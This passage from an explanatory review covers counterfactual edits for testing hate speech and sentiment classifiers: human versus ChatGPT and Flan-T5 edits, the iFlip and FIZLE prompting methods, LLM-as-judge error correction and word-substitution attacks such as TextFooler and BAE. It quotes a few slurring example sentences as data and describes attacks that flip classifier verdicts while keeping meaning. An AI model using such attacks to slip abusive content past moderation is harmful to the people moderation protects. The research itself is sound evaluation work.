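| ChatGPT | 11.64 | 14.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
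| Flan-T5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Polyjuice | 1.71 | 1.67 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

These figures show a trade-off between changing a post's true label and isolating what the classifier responds to. An edit that is too small may leave the label unchanged, in which case the classifier is correct to keep its verdict. A larger edit can change the label, but it may alter several things at once. For example, if a classifier flags the original sentence about engineering teachers but allows ChatGPT's version, the cause could be the loss of "not like", the new word "male" or the extra length. If it allows "I do not like engineering teachers", the cause can only be the removal of "female".

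Sen and colleagues attribute the failures of Polyjuice and Flan-T5 to insufficient changes. The models' edits did change too little of the meaning, but they didn't always change too few words. In the sexism data, Flan-T5 changed slightly more words than people did (2.6 against 2.42). Yet at least 57 of its 100 checked edits failed, a minimum that assumes all of Polyjuice's failed too, while Samory and colleagues had to discard only 2.3% of the human edits. People changed the words that mattered to the meaning, which fits the similarity scores. With about the same number of changes, the human edits were less similar to the originals than Flan-T5's were (0.81 against 0.91).

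The dilemma therefore depends partly on the generator's skill, and a better generator should be able to make edits that are both small and effective. Later prompting methods have made some progress. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) describes a method that revises a text repeatedly. It raised the share of flipped verdicts by 78.8% on average and lowered similarity by only about 5%, although a flipped verdict does not guarantee that the true label changed.

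### Training classifiers on flawed edits

Sen and colleagues trained classifiers on original texts alone, on originals plus the edits from one source, and on originals plus a mixture of human and machine edits. Each classifier got the same amount of training data. Edits made up half of the data for hate speech and a quarter for sexism. They tested the classifiers on unseen texts from the same source, on HateCheck, and on other datasets, three for sexism and four for hate speech.

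RoBERTa gave the best results. Adding human edits to its training data lowered its scores on texts from the same source as that data, but raised them on almost all the unfamiliar datasets. Human edits helped most with hate speech, followed by ChatGPT's, while the mixture of human and machine edits worked best for sexism. Training on edits from Polyjuice or Flan-T5 alone gave poor results on unfamiliar data. The main differences were statistically significant in all runs but one, though with tens of thousands of test texts, even a small difference would be significant.

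ChatGPT's edits came close to the human ones even though many had the wrong label. In the sexism data, few training labels were wrong as a result. If 14% of the edits were wrong and edits made up a quarter of the training data, failed edits accounted for wrong labels in about 3.5% of it. The same calculation for hate speech gives 21%, which is high, but half the roughly 42% for Polyjuice and Flan-T5.

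The kind of error probably matters too. A failed Flan-T5 edit is almost a copy of the original with the opposite label. For example, the claim that men are more willing to take risks than women is labelled sexist, while the claim that they are less willing is labelled harmless, so the classifier is trained to separate two claims that are equally sexist. A refusal labelled "hate" is also wrong, but it looks so little like an ordinary post that it may do less damage to verdicts on them.

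To find out which edits a classifier can learn from, Sen and colleagues used a measure called pointwise V-information (PVI). It compares the probability that a trained model gives to a text's assigned label with the probability that a model gives to that label without seeing the text:

PVI = log₂ p(label | text) − log₂ p(label | no text)

If both labels are equally common, the model gives each a probability of 0.5 when it doesn't see the text, so the highest possible score is 1. A negative score means the text moved the model towards the other label. ChatGPT's refusal to rewrite the "cancer" sentence scored −4.38, so the model gave the label "hate" a probability of about 2%.

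Four of the five hate speech edits with the lowest scores were ChatGPT refusals, so the measure helps find wrong labels. It can also mislead, because one of the five lowest-scoring edits in the sexism data seems good. In that edit, Flan-T5 changed "women sportscasters bug me" to "women sportscasters don't bug me".

An edit can score highly and still be bad. ChatGPT turned "My neighbour is from africa" into "My neighbor is a filthy African", and the five hate speech edits that were easiest to learn all contain the word "filthy". One of them, about the coronavirus, calls a disease filthy and attacks no group of people, but is still labelled "hate". A classifier trained on such edits can learn to rely on one word. Sen and colleagues suggest that human edits of hate speech made better training data because they were harder to learn.

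These results come from generators from 2023 and earlier, and their failure rates should not be assumed to hold for current models. Other work with language models has found better results. *Inclusive Counterfactual Generation* reports that hate speech detectors trained on counterfactuals from a language model can outperform those trained on human-written ones. It argues against minimal edits because they can leave offensive content in the text, and aims for inclusive rewrites instead. In *Labels or Input?* (2025), researchers produced neutral versions of hateful memes. Human raters judged them to be of high quality, and training on them improved the detectors' F1 scores.

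### Edits that add or remove the name of a group

An easy way to make a sexist sentence harmless is to remove the gender. ChatGPT changed "Women have more intuition than men" to "People have different levels of intuition regardless of gender", and a human editor changed "a Woman's role" to "a coworker's role". Both edits are valid, but if most edits work like this, the word "woman" will appear mainly in texts labelled sexist, and a classifier trained on the data can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of sexism.

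Suppose editors rewrite 100 sexist posts that contain the word "women" to make them harmless, and delete the word from 80 of them. The training data then contains the word in 100 sexist texts and 20 harmless ones, so if a classifier flags every text with "women" in it, 83% of the texts it flags are sexist. If the editors had kept the word in all 100 posts and changed something else, only half of the flagged texts would be sexist.

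Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) had already measured the effect in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, using human edits from the same two sources. They trained BERT with and without the edits, then tested the resulting models on HateCheck and on posts that contain gender words or the names of groups. The figures are percentages.

| Test texts | False positives, originals only | False positives, with edits | False negatives, originals only | False negatives, with edits |
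|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sexism, posts with gender words | 16 | 37 | 64 | 33 |
| Hate speech, posts that name groups | 36 | 43 | 44 | 24 |
| Sexism, HateCheck cases about women | 32 | 49 | 57 | 41 |
| Hate speech, all HateCheck cases | 24 | 8 | 35 | 13 |

Macro-F1 rose in all four comparisons, even though BERT flagged more harmless texts in the first three. It wrongly flagged more than twice as many posts with gender words as before. Some of those posts may come from people describing or reporting sexism they have faced, and a platform that removed the posts would silence the people it means to protect.

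The exception in the last row supports the explanation. About 55% of the human hate speech edits changed words that express emotion, so an edit could turn hatred into affection and keep the group's name. BERT trained on these edits correctly allowed sentences like "I absolutely adore Muslims", which the other version of BERT had flagged. BERT trained only on edits that changed gender or identity words had the highest false positive rate on HateCheck for both tasks. Training on an equal mixture of these and other edits reduced that rate for hate speech without lowering F1.

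The risk may be greater with ChatGPT, which in the 2023 comparison deleted the names of groups from hate speech more often than people did. The example in its prompt kept both "girls" and "boys" and changed the opinion about their handwriting, but ChatGPT often did not follow that pattern. Sen and colleagues also found that hateful edits were easier to learn when the editor had added an identity word, so a classifier could learn from those edits, too, to falsely associate identity words with hate.

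Language models have also had trouble with a related task in Dutch. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) tested counterfactual fairness, which generally means that a classifier's verdict should not depend on which group a text mentions. Training a Dutch version of BERT on edits from two other methods made it fairer, but training it on edits from language models did not, particularly for toxic texts. This may be because unrealistic edits added noise to the training data.

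## Prompting methods that keep revising until the verdict flips

Sen and colleagues did not check during generation whether an edit had worked, and many of their edits left the true label unchanged. Other researchers have tried guiding the generator towards the words that matter, or testing each edit on a classifier and asking for another if the verdict stays the same. Their experiments use film reviews, news stories and pairs of sentences, so the success rates may not carry over to moderation.

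### Guiding the generator

The simplest method is a single instruction. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked chat models to make a film review positive and added "Make as few edits as possible." One review called a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly awful and criticized Kelly's Irish accent. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 wrote a new, longer review that recommended the film as "a must-see for anyone interested in Australian history".

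When the researchers asked for the opposite of the current sentiment instead, Llama 2 kept the sentences but replaced words within them. It changed "awful" to "fantastic" and "worst" to "best", but it also changed "important" to "unimportant" and swapped "America" and "Australia". Llama 2 classified both new texts as positive, so both edits counted as successes.

*Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called FIZLE. Its "naive" version again uses a single instruction. In the "guided" version, the language model lists the words that caused the label, then changes as few of them as possible. Neither version needs training data or worked examples.

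*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both kinds of prompt with the sentence "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." Given the single instruction, the model wrote "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising." Given the guided prompt, it listed "dull, predictable, failed, engage" and then wrote "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and managed to engage the audience." The second edit is repetitive but changes three words, while the first has an edit distance of seven.

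FLARE, an earlier method by the FIZLE team, adds another step. In *Towards LLM-guided Causal Explainability for Black-box Text Classifiers* (2023), the language model first identifies the underlying features that led to the verdict, then finds the words that express them, and then edits the text. In the review above, one feature might be boredom, expressed by the word "dull".

In FIZLE and FLARE, the language model sees only the text and its label, so it has to guess which words decided the label. It will probably list the words a human reader would pick. If a toxicity filter flags a post because it mentions Muslims, the language model may well list the insults instead.

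CGG, a method by Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, gets this information from the classifier. It uses feature attribution, which scores each word's contribution to the verdict, for instance by removing words and measuring how the classifier's probabilities change. According to Wang and colleagues, CGG lists the highest-scoring 25% of words in a prompt, along with a few worked examples, and instructs the generator to change the listed words.

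In *DISCO*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) generated many edits to sentence pairs for natural language inference, then discarded most of the bad ones. A program split the first sentence of each pair into phrases. The researchers blanked out each phrase in turn and had GPT-3 fill the gap to fit a new label, because they couldn't know in advance which phrase would change the label.

Simple rules then removed outputs that copied the prompt or used a negation as a shortcut. A separate model, already trained for the task, scored the rest by how far the edit raised the probability of the new label:

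Δ = p(new label | edited pair) − p(new label | original pair)

If this model gave "contradiction" a probability of 0.05 before the edit and 0.90 after it, the shift would be 0.85, and the edit would be a good candidate to keep.

Human annotators then labelled a sample of 510 pairs without seeing the originals. They gave the intended label to 83.1% of the DISCO pairs and 82.6% of the human-edited pairs. The paper calls this figure a label flip rate, and here it measures changes in the true label. The DISCO figure covers only edits that survived the filter, so GPT-3's unfiltered output was probably worse.

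### How iFlip revises an edit

Wang and colleagues put the classifier under study into the process itself. Their method, iFlip, has three steps:

1. The generator receives the text, the classifier's verdict, a target label and a short hint about the task. It tries to reach the target label with minimal changes.
2. The classifier labels the edited text. If it assigns the target label, the process stops and returns that text.
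3. Otherwise the generator receives its last attempt with feedback, revises it and returns to step 2. The main experiments allow up to five revisions.

The feedback can be the classifier's confidence in its verdict, a list of the words that most influenced the verdict, or a criticism that the generator writes in response to one prompt and uses in the next. A combined version supplies all three.

In one example, BERT had classified a news story as business, and the target label was world news. The story reported that the mining company Gold Fields had won an appeal in its fight against a $7.1 billion takeover. The generator first turned the appeal into a "global appeal to address international concerns", but BERT still chose business. The generator then removed the rival company and made the story about a worldwide debate on mining and international stability, which BERT classified as world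 news.

The researchers measure the value of extra attempts with flip@k, the share of texts whose verdict flips at least once within k iterations. If four out of ten reviews flip on the first attempt, two more on the second, one more on the third and the other three never flip, then flip@1 is 40%, flip@2 is 60%, and flip@k is 70% from the third attempt on. The measure can't fall as k grows, so a method with several attempts has a built-in advantage over a method with one.

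### More flips, but not always small edits

The researchers compared iFlip with CGG, Causal What-Ifs and the naive version of FIZLE. In Causal What-Ifs, by Narendra and Chatterjee, a language model reflects on its own edits for up to five rounds, without outside feedback. Even after an edit succeeds, the model keeps looking for a smaller one.

The table shows results for edits by Qwen3-32B, an open language model, tested on BERT. Each cell gives the share of verdicts that flipped, followed by the edited text's average cosine similarity to the original. For inference, Qwen3-32B edited either the first sentence or the second.

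| Method | Film reviews | News topics | Inference, first sentence edited | Inference, second sentence edited |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FIZLE (naive) | 68.4% / 0.90 | 16.4% / 0.86 | 45.4% / 0.90 | 52.4% / 0.92 |
| CGG | 86.3% / 0.88 | 36.4% / 0.70 | 20.0% / 0.88 | 28.3% / 0.94 |
| Causal What-Ifs | 84.8% / 0.82 | 43.6% / 0.57 | 48.2% / 0.84 | 51.8% / 0.92 |
| iFlip, important words (AttnLRP) | 100.0% / 0.86 | 74.6% / 0.51 | 44.8% / 0.88 | 61.0% / 0.87 |
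| iFlip, written criticism | 98.0% / 0.88 | 73.2% / 0.54 | 59.6% / 0.90 | 75.4% / 0.91 |
| iFlip, combined | 97.0% / 0.87 | 97.5% / 0.47 | 51.2% / 0.92 | 60.7% / 0.93 |

On film reviews, iFlip flipped up to 100% of verdicts with only a small loss of similarity. On news topics, the combined version flipped 97.5%, compared with 16% for FIZLE, but similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.47. Many of these texts, like the revised Gold Fields story, are hardly small edits.

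The sentiment of a film review often depends on a few words of praise or blame, while a news story contains many clues to its topic. For example, CGG changed a story about a Senate vote on tax relief for manufacturers into one about a vote on research funding for innovators, and BERT still classified it as business. Verdicts on posts with one decisive insult may therefore be easier to flip than verdicts on posts that are hostile throughout.

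### What the extra attempts and the feedback contribute

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method to find out how much that part contributes. Wang and colleagues did this with a smaller generator, OLMo2-7B. The figures are again the percentages of BERT's verdicts that flipped.

| Method | Film reviews | News topics | Inference, first sentence edited | Inference, second sentence edited |
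|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FIZLE (naive), one attempt | 58.5 | 30.8 | 30.5 | 40.4 |
| iFlip without feedback | 96.4 | 74.2 | 50.8 | 77.8 |
| iFlip with randomly chosen words | 97.0 | 79.4 | 67.2 | 76.4 |
| iFlip with the best real feedback for each task | 98.5 | 80.2 | 66.0 | 82.6 |

Most of the improvement over FIZLE came without feedback. Randomly chosen words worked almost as well as real feedback on two tasks, and slightly better than any real feedback on a third. Pointing the generator to the most important words instead of the least important raised the flip rate by only about 1% on average, but it made the edits 11% smaller.

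Even the repeated attempts contributed little on film reviews. Qwen3-32B averaged 0.05 revisions per review, so at most about one review in twenty needed any. iFlip's opening prompt must therefore account for most of its lead over FIZLE on these reviews. Repeated attempts mattered more for news topics, which averaged 1.5 revisions, and for inference, which averaged about three.

When revision continued after the first flip instead of stopping there, the success rate of OLMo2-7B with confidence feedback fell from 96% to 68% on film reviews and from 66% to 34% on inference with the first sentence edited. After a flip, the prompts included instructions to move the text closer to the original while keeping the new label, which may explain why further revision often undid the flip.

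In one case, the second sentence of a pair described a man making designs in the dirt outside. The generator changed it to a man cleaning a carpet indoors, and BERT correctly switched from "neutral" to "contradiction". In the next revision the generator brought back the man in the dirt alongside the carpet cleaner, and BERT returned to "neutral".

### A flipped verdict can hide either kind of error

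iFlip stops when the classifier's verdict changes, whether or not the true label has changed. It can therefore return label-changing and label-preserving edits together, without marking which is which.

A pair from the inference data shows how this goes wrong. The first sentence described a girl pushing a scooter over grass, with trees in the background, and the second read "The girl is outside." BERT labeled the pair neutral, although the second sentence follows from the first. The target label was contradiction. The generator's first edit moved the girl indoors, which a human reader would accept as a contradiction, but BERT still labeled the pair neutral, so the process rejected a good edit and continued. Three rounds later, the girl was riding her scooter indoors, and BERT classified "The girl is outside" as following from this. That verdict is wrong and misses the target, but the paper's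 formula for the flip rate counts any change of verdict.

The same could happen with moderation. In the earlier made-up example of 100 edited posts, iFlip would accept the 75 that the classifier allowed, including 15 that were still hateful. It would revise the other 25 again, although 20 were already harmless.

Further revision could make the edits less useful. Several classifiers in the HateCheck study flagged many sentences like "I love immigrants". If revision continued until such a classifier changed its verdict, the generator might have to keep rewriting until it had removed the group's name. Testers would then never see the classifier's mistake, because every successful output flips the verdict. They can find cases where a classifier wrongly keeps its verdict only among the edits that iFlip rejects.

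A transfer test by Wang and colleagues gives some indirect evidence about how often the true label changed, because a changed label should usually flip a second classifier too. They took edits that had flipped BERT's verdict and tested them on RoBERTa. Of the film reviews edited by Qwen3-32B with AttnLRP feedback, 93% also flipped RoBERTa's verdict, so most of these edits probably worked as intended.

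The inference results are less reassuring. When Qwen3-32B edited the second sentence, iFlip with written criticism flipped 75% of BERT's verdicts and 67% of RoBERTa's. FIZLE's edits flipped 52% of BERT's verdicts but 81% of RoBERTa's. Perhaps BERT missed many real changes of meaning, so iFlip rejected good edits and kept revising until it found a weakness in BERT.

The edits also helped as training data for film reviews but not for inference. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on original texts plus edits by OLMo2-7B and tested them on counterfactuals written by people. For film reviews, adding the edits raised accuracy from 50% to between 71% and 91%, depending on the feedback. For inference with the first sentence edited, accuracy without the edits was 33%, no better than guessing among three labels. Adding them left it between 27% and 33%. Training with human-written edits raised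 it to 51%, so wrong labels on iFlip's edits are a plausible cause of the failure.

The user study is too small to settle the question. Three people used a scale from 1 to 6 to rate the edits that each of three methods made to ten news stories. Average overall satisfaction was 5.13 for iFlip with written criticism, 2.93 for FIZLE and 2.67 for CGG. The instructions defined a flip as a change in the model's label, not the true one, and included an example of an edit that deserved a low score for completeness: "The company reported lower profits this sports quarter." The model labels this sports, though it is plainly still business. iFlip averaged 5.10 for completeness, so the raters mostly thought its texts fitted their new labels, but ten stories are too few to show how common the exceptions are.

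Edits that flip a model's verdict can help train a smaller model to imitate it. In *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*, Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) had a language model such as GPT-4o make minimal edits, like changing "I loved the movie" to "I hated the movie", and checked that each edit flipped the larger model's verdict. With one training method, a small model trained on four film reviews and their four edits reached 86% accuracy, compared with 76% when trained on eight ordinary reviews. The true label matters less here because the small model is supposed to copy the larger one's verdicts, including its mistakes.

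An attacker wants to flip the classifier's verdict without changing the text's true label. TREPAT, a method for rewording misinformation, searches for edits that flip the verdict but keep the meaning. A moderation test needs a separate judge to decide whether an edit changed the true label, and the choice of judge creates further problems.

### When a model edits texts to change its own verdict

The same language model can also be both classifier and editor. It classifies a text, edits the text to change its own verdict, and then classifies the result. Researchers call such an edit a counterfactual self-explanation, because it is supposed to show what the verdict depended on. If a chatbot moderator told someone which words to change, that person would want to know whether the edited post would pass.

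Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten open models on film reviews and on pairs of sentences, where the task was to determine whether one sentence followed from the other. They used three prompts: a direct instruction, the same instruction given in the conversation where the model had made its original decision, and FIZLE's guided prompt. The table shows how often, in per cent, each of six models changed its own verdicts.

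| Model | Reviews, direct | Reviews, same conversation | Reviews, guided | Pairs, direct | Pairs, same conversation | Pairs, guided |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 1B | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 22.4 | 26.1 | 10.8 |
| Llama 8B | 79.9 | 96.5 | 93.5 | 64.8 | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| Llama 70B | 82.4 | 96.0 | 89.4 | 87.2 | 90.9 | 87.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 16.6 | 9.0 | 11.6 | 52.8 | 46.0 | 55.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 64.8 | 75.4 | 80.9 | 80.0 | 87.1 | 85.4 |
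| Qwen 72B | 94.0 | 84.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.2 | 92.0 |

Model size mattered most. Each doubling of the parameter count went with an increase of about 12 percentage points across all the models, tasks and prompts. But the increase was uneven, and on film reviews the 8-billion-parameter Llama model did about as well as the 70-billion-parameter one. All ten models date from 2024, so current ones may do better.

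The choice of prompt made less difference. Averaged over the ten models and two tasks, the success rates were 62% for the direct instruction, 65% within the same conversation and 63% for the guided prompt. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that the guided prompt makes the edits look more convincing but less faithful to the model's behaviour. They have good evidence for the first claim. In 15 of 20 comparisons the guided prompt gave the highest share of changes in passages that people had marked as decisive, and in 15 it gave the smallest edits. The second claim holds mainly for the largest Qwen models. The guided prompt flipped more verdicts than the direct instruction in 11 of the 20 cases.

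When a model's edit doesn't flip its own verdict, its explanation was wrong in that case, but Madsen and colleagues point out that another prompt, or another answer to the same prompt, might have succeeded. They therefore tried six wordings with Llama 2 and found that the wording made little difference on film reviews. Across five models and four tasks, Llama 2 and Mistral succeeded consistently only on film reviews, and Falcon performed poorly throughout. Success rates can also be low because a weak model that answers "negative" to almost every review will rarely flip its verdict, however good its edit is.

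Success is also ambiguous, because a model can pass without any special access to its own decisions. Madsen and colleagues recheck the edited text in a new conversation, since a model that can still see the request might give the expected answer. But if the model classifies reviews much as people do and can write a clearly positive one, its second verdict will almost certainly be "positive" even in a new conversation. Llama 2 passed this way when it replaced the complaint about the Ned Kelly film with a new review, although that edit doesn't show which words led to the original verdict.

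## Who decides whether the true label changed

If the same language model edits a text and then judges its label, researchers need neither a second model nor human readers, but the model may repeat its editing mistakes when judging. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues compared several kinds of model judge with 90 people.

Three sizes of Qwen2.5 and two of Llama 3 edited film reviews, news stories and sentence pairs with FIZLE and FLARE, the prompting methods described above. Seven judges then labelled each generator's edits. There were 15 judges in all, and each stood in one of these relations to the generator:

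- **Same model:** Qwen2.5-7B judges its own edits.
- **Same family:** the larger Qwen2.5-72B judges them.
- **Distilled:** the judge has the generator's size and architecture, but its developers trained it further on text from a stronger third model.
- **Independent and fine-tuned:** BERT or RoBERTa judges the edits after training on labelled examples from the same dataset.
- **Independent and not fine-tuned:** Phi-4 or Mistral Large judges them with only a short instruction that lists the possible labels.

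Ninety native English speakers each read 15 edited texts and chose the best label for each one. The researchers report a human rate, which is the share of edits whose human label differed from the original true label, based on 45 edits for each of the 30 combinations of generator, method and dataset. Agreement between readers was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55. The researchers say that at least two people read each text, but the participants made only 1,350 readings and the human rates cover 1,350 texts, an average of one reader per text.

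Independent judges without fine-tuning agreed best with people. They came closest to the human rate 2.17 times as often as they came farthest from it. That ratio was 0.83 for distilled judges and 0.54 for fine-tuned independent judges, so both types came farthest more often than closest.

A model's performance on unedited text was a poor guide to how well it judged edited text. On unedited news stories, BERT had an F1 score of 95 and Phi-4 only 80. But when Qwen2.5-7B edited news stories with FIZLE, people found that 80% of the edits had changed the topic, compared with 61% according to Phi-4's labels and 35% according to BERT's. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues suspect that training on the dataset biases a judge. BERT may have learned to rely on words that the generator left in place, as the film review classifiers did with "horror" and "romantic". Using a second toxicity classifier as the judge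 in a moderation test would carry the same risk, since it may share the weaknesses of the classifier under test.

### How far the judges were from the readers

The main results table lists differences between human and model rates. According to the text, the researchers subtracted the human rate from the judge's rate, but the numbers make sense only as the human rate minus the judge's rate. On sentence pairs, the human rate was always 100% and the printed differences are positive. If they were judge minus human, the judges would have found label changes in more than 100% of the edits.

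These examples all use FIZLE. Rates are percentages, and differences are in percentage points.

| Edited texts | Judge | Readers' rate | Judge's rate | Printed difference |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Film reviews, edited by Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 62.22 | 85.80 | −23.58 |
| Sentence pairs, edited by Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 100.00 | 55.80 | +44.20 |
| Film reviews, edited by Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 70B | 42.22 | 85.60 | −43.38 |
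| Film reviews, edited by Llama 3 70B | Phi-4 | 42.22 | 84.60 | −42.38 |

In the first row, the judge counted about 86% of the edits as successful and people counted 62%, so the judge overstated the generator's success. In the second row, the judge found a changed label in 56% of the pairs and people found one in all of them, so the judge understated the generator's success. Across the table, judges overstated success in 64 of 70 comparisons on film reviews and understated it in all 70 on sentence pairs. The exceptions on reviews all come from Llama 3 8B with FLARE. Even the best judges differed from people by 22.78 points on average.

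The last two rows show that using an independent judge doesn't solve the problem. Llama 3 70B overrated its own edits by 43 points, and Phi-4, from another company, overrated them by almost as much. Both models probably judged a few words of praise or blame to be enough to change a review's sentiment when people did not.

A judge can come close to the readers' rate of changed labels just because it tends to report few changes. Among the edits made with FLARE, Mistral Large's rate was the closest to the readers' on four of the five sets of film reviews and the farthest on all five sets of sentence pairs. In all nine cases it reported fewer changed labels than any other judge, which helped where the others reported too many and hurt where they reported too few. Even when the overall rates are similar, a judge may disagree with the readers on individual texts, because its errors in one direction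 can cancel those in the other.

The human rates are uncertain too. With 45 texts, a rate of 62% has a margin of error of about 14 points. The perfect score on sentence pairs is also suspicious, since readers rejected the original label in all 450 cases, whichever model had written the edit. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues think inserted keywords may have swayed the readers, in which case the model judges were sometimes right when they disagreed with the readers.

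Some edits leave a text with no clear true label, and a reader could defend either the old label or the new one. Llama 3 70B tried to turn a baseball report into business news by writing that the pitcher Randy Johnson "struck out 14 deals in 8 1/3 quarters" and that his team had ended a losing streak in the stock market. One judge called the result sports at the start of the written reasoning and business at the end.

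### Correcting a judge's rate

If people label a sample of the texts, researchers can estimate how often the judge is wrong and correct its overall rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula from medical testing. Let θ be the true share of edits that changed the label, q₁ the share of changed labels that the judge recognises as changed, and q₀ the share of unchanged labels that it recognises as unchanged. The judge will then report the rate

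p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

and solving for θ gives the correction

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a judge recognises 90% of changed labels and 70% of unchanged ones. If 50% of the edits changed the label, it will mark 60% as changed, and if 95% did, it will mark 87%. Its estimate is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when the true rate is above that. This may partly explain the opposite signs for reviews and sentence pairs, since the readers' rates were between 42% and 73% for reviews and 100% for pairs.

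The correction needs a judge that is clearly better than chance, because the denominator shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) also warns against measuring a judge's error rates on one model's output and reusing them for another's. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, the denominator was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. In his biology tests, a comparison that used shared error rates confidently ranked the wrong model higher. A judge checked on Llama's edits therefore needs a new check before it rates Qwen's.

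### Why human readers need a baseline

People also make mistakes, and Wang, Nguyen and colleagues did not have their participants label the unedited texts. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy did in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023). They studied nine attacks that replace words in a text to change a classifier's verdict without changing the true label. The attacks targeted versions of DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, trained to detect the sentiment of film and business reviews.

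The researchers recruited 378 adults. In the first part of the survey, each participant labelled five attacked and five original reviews as positive or negative, in random order. No review was longer than 50 words, and nobody saw both versions of the same review in this part. Participants gave the expected label to 71.86% of the attacked texts and 88.78% of the originals.

The attacks did not necessarily change the true label of the other 28% of texts, because participants also gave an unexpected label to 11% of the unedited originals. Some of those reviews were probably ambiguous, some may have been mislabeled in the dataset, and some participants may have clicked carelessly. The same problems affect the attacked texts, so their agreement rate should be compared with the originals' 88.78%, not with 100%.

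The baseline matters even more for the individual attacks:

| Texts | Expected label (%) |
|---|---:|
| Originals | 88.8 |
| IGA | 87.5 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8 |
| TextFooler | 85.9 |
| FGA | 84.2 |
| PWWS | 74.8 |
| BERTAttack | 71.1 |
| PSO | 63.5 |
| BAE | 55.4 |
| CLARE | 55.4 |

The top four attacks did not differ significantly from the originals in the first row. Without that baseline, IGA would seem to have changed the true label of one text in eight. With BAE and CLARE, participants agreed with the expected label barely more often than they would have by chance. Both attacks use a language model to propose words that fit the surrounding sentence, but a word can fit a sentence and still reverse its meaning.

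The number of replaced words did not predict whether the true label changed, but more replacements made texts less clear and more suspicious. Participants thought a computer had altered 60% of the attacked texts and 21% of the originals.

### From flips to real errors

Dyrmishi and colleagues showed people only attacked texts that had already flipped the classifier's verdict. Their figure can therefore correct an attack success rate:

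share of real errors = share of attempts that flip the verdict × share of those flips that keep the true label

If 80% of attempts flip the verdict and 72% of those keep the true label, the flip is an error in about 58% of all attempts (0.80 × 0.72). In another 22%, the true label also changed, so the flip is correct.

The 72% includes the readers' own mistakes, which the formula for model judges can remove. If people also recognise the right label 88.78% of the time for edited texts, whether or not the edit changed it, the share of flips that kept the true label is (0.7186 + 0.8878 − 1) / (0.8878 + 0.8878 − 1), or about 78%, and the share of real errors rises from 58% to about 63%. This assumption favours the attacks in one respect and their critics in another, because edited texts are harder to read and confused readers may err in either direction, so a cautious report would give both the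 corrected and uncorrected figures.

The correction can also change which attack looks strongest. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), crowd workers attacked film reviews by replacing single words, while a screen showed how each change affected a RoBERTa classifier's verdict. Four algorithms attacked the same 170 reviews, and other people then rated the sentiment of the edited reviews. The last column is the product of the first two.

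| Attacker | Verdict flipped (%) | Flips that kept the sentiment (%) | Real errors (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SememePSO | 100.0 | 82 | 82 |
| TextFooler | 99.4 | 93 | 92 |
| People | 48.8 | 58 | 28 |
| BAE | 43.0 | 82 | 35 |
| Genetic | 38.2 | 86 | 33 |

Before the correction, people flip verdicts more often than BAE and the Genetic algorithm do, and SememePSO flips them slightly more often than TextFooler. The correction reverses both rankings. The last column is approximate because Mozes and colleagues left out 80 texts whose average rating was exactly in the middle of the scale.

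BAE kept the label far more often here than in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues (82% against 55%). One reason is probably that Mozes and colleagues averaged several people's ratings, which removes some individual mistakes. The length of the reviews may matter too. TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", which reverses the phrase's meaning, but raters still found the whole review very negative. In a text of 20 words, such a swap could easily change the true label. Many abusive posts are short, so edits may keep the true label less often in them than in long film reviews.

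People still need to check whether the true label changed, even after automatic filtering. In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) trained a paraphrasing model to flip verdicts on financial news. They rejected any paraphrase that seemed to contradict the original, had a cosine similarity to it below 0.8 or read like bad English. When people checked a small sample of the remaining texts, only 59% had kept their true label, compared with 50% for the strongest rival attack under the same filters. Before it was trained as an attacker, the paraphrasing model kept the label in every checked case, but it flipped verdicts only about an eighth as often. TaeBench, a collection of attacked toxic texts, also relies on filtering.

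Multiplying the two percentages would be a mistake here because they count different things. Roth and colleagues count an attack as successful if any of 48 paraphrases works, and on average more than 27 did. The 59% refers to single paraphrases. An attacker who reads through 27 candidates will usually find one that keeps the meaning, so the share of original texts open to a real attack could be much higher than the product.

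### When readers disagree about the label

All these calculations assume that careful readers can find the true label. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people agree on the label or that a fixed procedure has resolved their disagreement. This is reasonable for most film reviews but doubtful for hate speech.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts that three crowd workers each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. Carelessness explains only part of this. The workers also marked the words that justified their choice, and two who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive had often marked much the same words but drawn the line between the two labels differently.

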